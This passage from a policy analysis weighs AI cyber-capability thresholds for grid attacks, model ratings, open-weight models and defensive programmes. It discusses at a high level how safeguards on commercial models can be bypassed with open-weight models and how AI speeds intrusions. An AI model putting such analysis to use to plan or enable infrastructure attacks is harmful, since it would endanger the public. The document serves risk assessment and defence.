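GovAI concludes that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly measures aimed specifically at that scenario. A model that let low-skilled groups carry out such an attack would probably have raised serious concerns in other areas first, and it isn't clear that a model would change the risk from the most capable states. The report suggests that a threshold of around $10 billion may be more useful for grid attacks, because attacks of that size appear qualitatively easier.

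At the same cost per person-hour, $10 billion corresponds to about 1.7 billion person-hours, or roughly 70 million people without power for a day or 10 million for a week. This lower threshold is still high, at about 1,000 times the size of the 2015 attack in Ukraine. But an attacker could reach it with a single very large collapse, without having to keep the power off for days while engineers tried to restore it. The accidental blackout of 2003 came fairly close. A model might therefore make a $10 billion attack feasible well before it could help with a $100 billion one.

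The lower threshold also has drawbacks. More models would reach it, including some that would never contribute to an attack, and safeguards can hinder the security staff who need these models for defence. I still expect the earlier warning to outweigh these drawbacks, because safeguards take time to build and a threshold that models reach only once they are dangerous offers little protection.

It is also hard to estimate damage in dollars from what a model can do. Johansmeyer describes two blackouts that hit New York under similar conditions, in 1965 and 1977. Only the second led to civil unrest, which may have caused up to 80% of that blackout's economic damage. No test of a model could predict that difference. A company can measure whether a model takes over a simulated network, but it needs a long chain of assumptions to estimate whether that could lead to $10 billion in damage.

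Murray and colleagues make the broader criticism that capability thresholds don't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson and colleagues, 2026) finds the existing cyber thresholds fragmented and explores connecting them to risk using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that give each event a probability based on the events that lead to it. This is a more careful version of the table above and has the same weakness, since somebody has to supply the numbers.

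OpenAI's thresholds for cyber capability are High and Critical. Under its April 2025 rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, OpenAI has rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI said that its results support the rating.

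The definition of "Critical" concerns what a model can do to computers, so the rating doesn't mean that either model could cause a blackout of any particular size. A model could take over a power company's network without being able to use it to cause a blackout. This makes the rating more useful as a warning, because the model's developer can test for the ability before anyone knows how to use it to cause $10 billion of damage.

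### When anyone can download the model

Thresholds and safeguards work only while a developer controls access to its model. If someone asks a commercial model for help with an attack, the model can refuse, and the developer may notice and close the account. An open-weight model runs on the user's own computers, so the developer can't see the request or cut off access.

IFP, a technology policy think tank, estimates that models with the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview are on average only months ahead of open-weight or Chinese ones. If the same gap applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, comparable open-weight models would appear during 2027. But the average gap is weak evidence of the gap in any one skill. In Frenos's study, the best open-weight model succeeded in 36% of its attempts to plan an attack, compared with about 90% for the strongest commercial models.

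Open-weight models would matter most to low-skilled groups and criminals, who have few other ways around a company's safeguards. States have more options, such as stealing a model, which another respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says costs a lot less than training one.

A threshold at a leading company therefore gives grid operators more time, possibly less than a year, and how much that helps depends on what they do with it. IFP thinks that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, has moved quickly but not quickly enough. The corporation has recognised that cyberattacks on data centres could endanger the grid, but has so far issued only voluntary guidance.

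### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

AI can also help the people who protect the grid, and in some ways they are better placed to use it than attackers are. They have accurate data on their own systems and permission to test them. If an AI system suggests a fix that might not work, they can try it on spare equipment first, while an attacker usually has to experiment on the real system and risk being detected.

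Because the chances in the table are multiplied together, defenders can greatly reduce the risk without making any barrier perfect. If they halve both the attackers' chance of getting in and the chance that an outage lasts a week, the risk in the last column falls by three quarters, to one blackout in about 1,700 years.

Several programmes try to do this. The US Energy Department's Project Armor is a five-year effort to protect important energy sites by assessing and upgrading their computer and physical security (MeriTalk, 2026). According to S&P Global, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies to fix flaws before attackers use them. It also directed agencies to help local utilities and other small organisations get AI security tools. The association of public power utilities runs a separate programme, with Energy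 Department money, to assess its members' office and industrial systems.

AI companies have given some defenders early access to their models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software, and CSIS reports that the project offered $100 million in credits to more than 150 companies and the US government. Amazon's cloud business says AI has cut the time its engineers need to analyse security logs from six hours to seven minutes, according to POWER magazine's *Project Glasswing*. The figure is Amazon's own, and most utilities have far fewer security staff.

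Smaller organisations might gain even more in relative terms. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argues that organisations short of money and expertise, including much of critical infrastructure, stand to benefit most from defensive AI. For example, a utility with one IT employee gains more than Amazon does from an assistant that works around the clock.

But the utility has to get the assistant and act on what it finds. CSIS's *Who Pays?* expects organisations that can afford the best models to suffer fewer breaches, which leaves poorer ones as easier targets. Fixing flaws also takes time. POWER magazine notes that utilities can take days to install updates, while Palo Alto Networks, a security company, says the fastest AI-assisted attackers take 25 minutes to go from breaking in to stealing data. An attacker can use a newly discovered flaw at once, but a power station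 may have to wait until its next planned shutdown to fix it.

Defensive AI can also create new weaknesses. People who operate equipment by hand are a barrier that hackers can't breach by computer, and they also restore service when the computers fail. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that if utilities replace these people with AI systems, attackers get something new to manipulate and recovery may become harder.

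Some of the most useful preparations have little to do with AI. CSIS points out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA is supposed to coordinate the response to a major attack but lacks clear authority to direct other departments. It recommends a physical operations centre where officials can work together even if digital communications fail. Such a centre would shorten an outage whether or not the attackers had used AI to plan it, and would also help after a storm.

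Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders probably depends on the size of the attack. A small utility that is slow to update its systems and has no access to the best AI models may well fall behind attackers, so local outages could become more common. A week-long national blackout is harder to plan without knowledge held mostly by the grid's operators, who can use AI to find dangerous combinations of failures and prepare for them. They keep that advantage only if they protect their grid models and operating data, which would give an attacker who stole them much of what AI systems currently can't supply.
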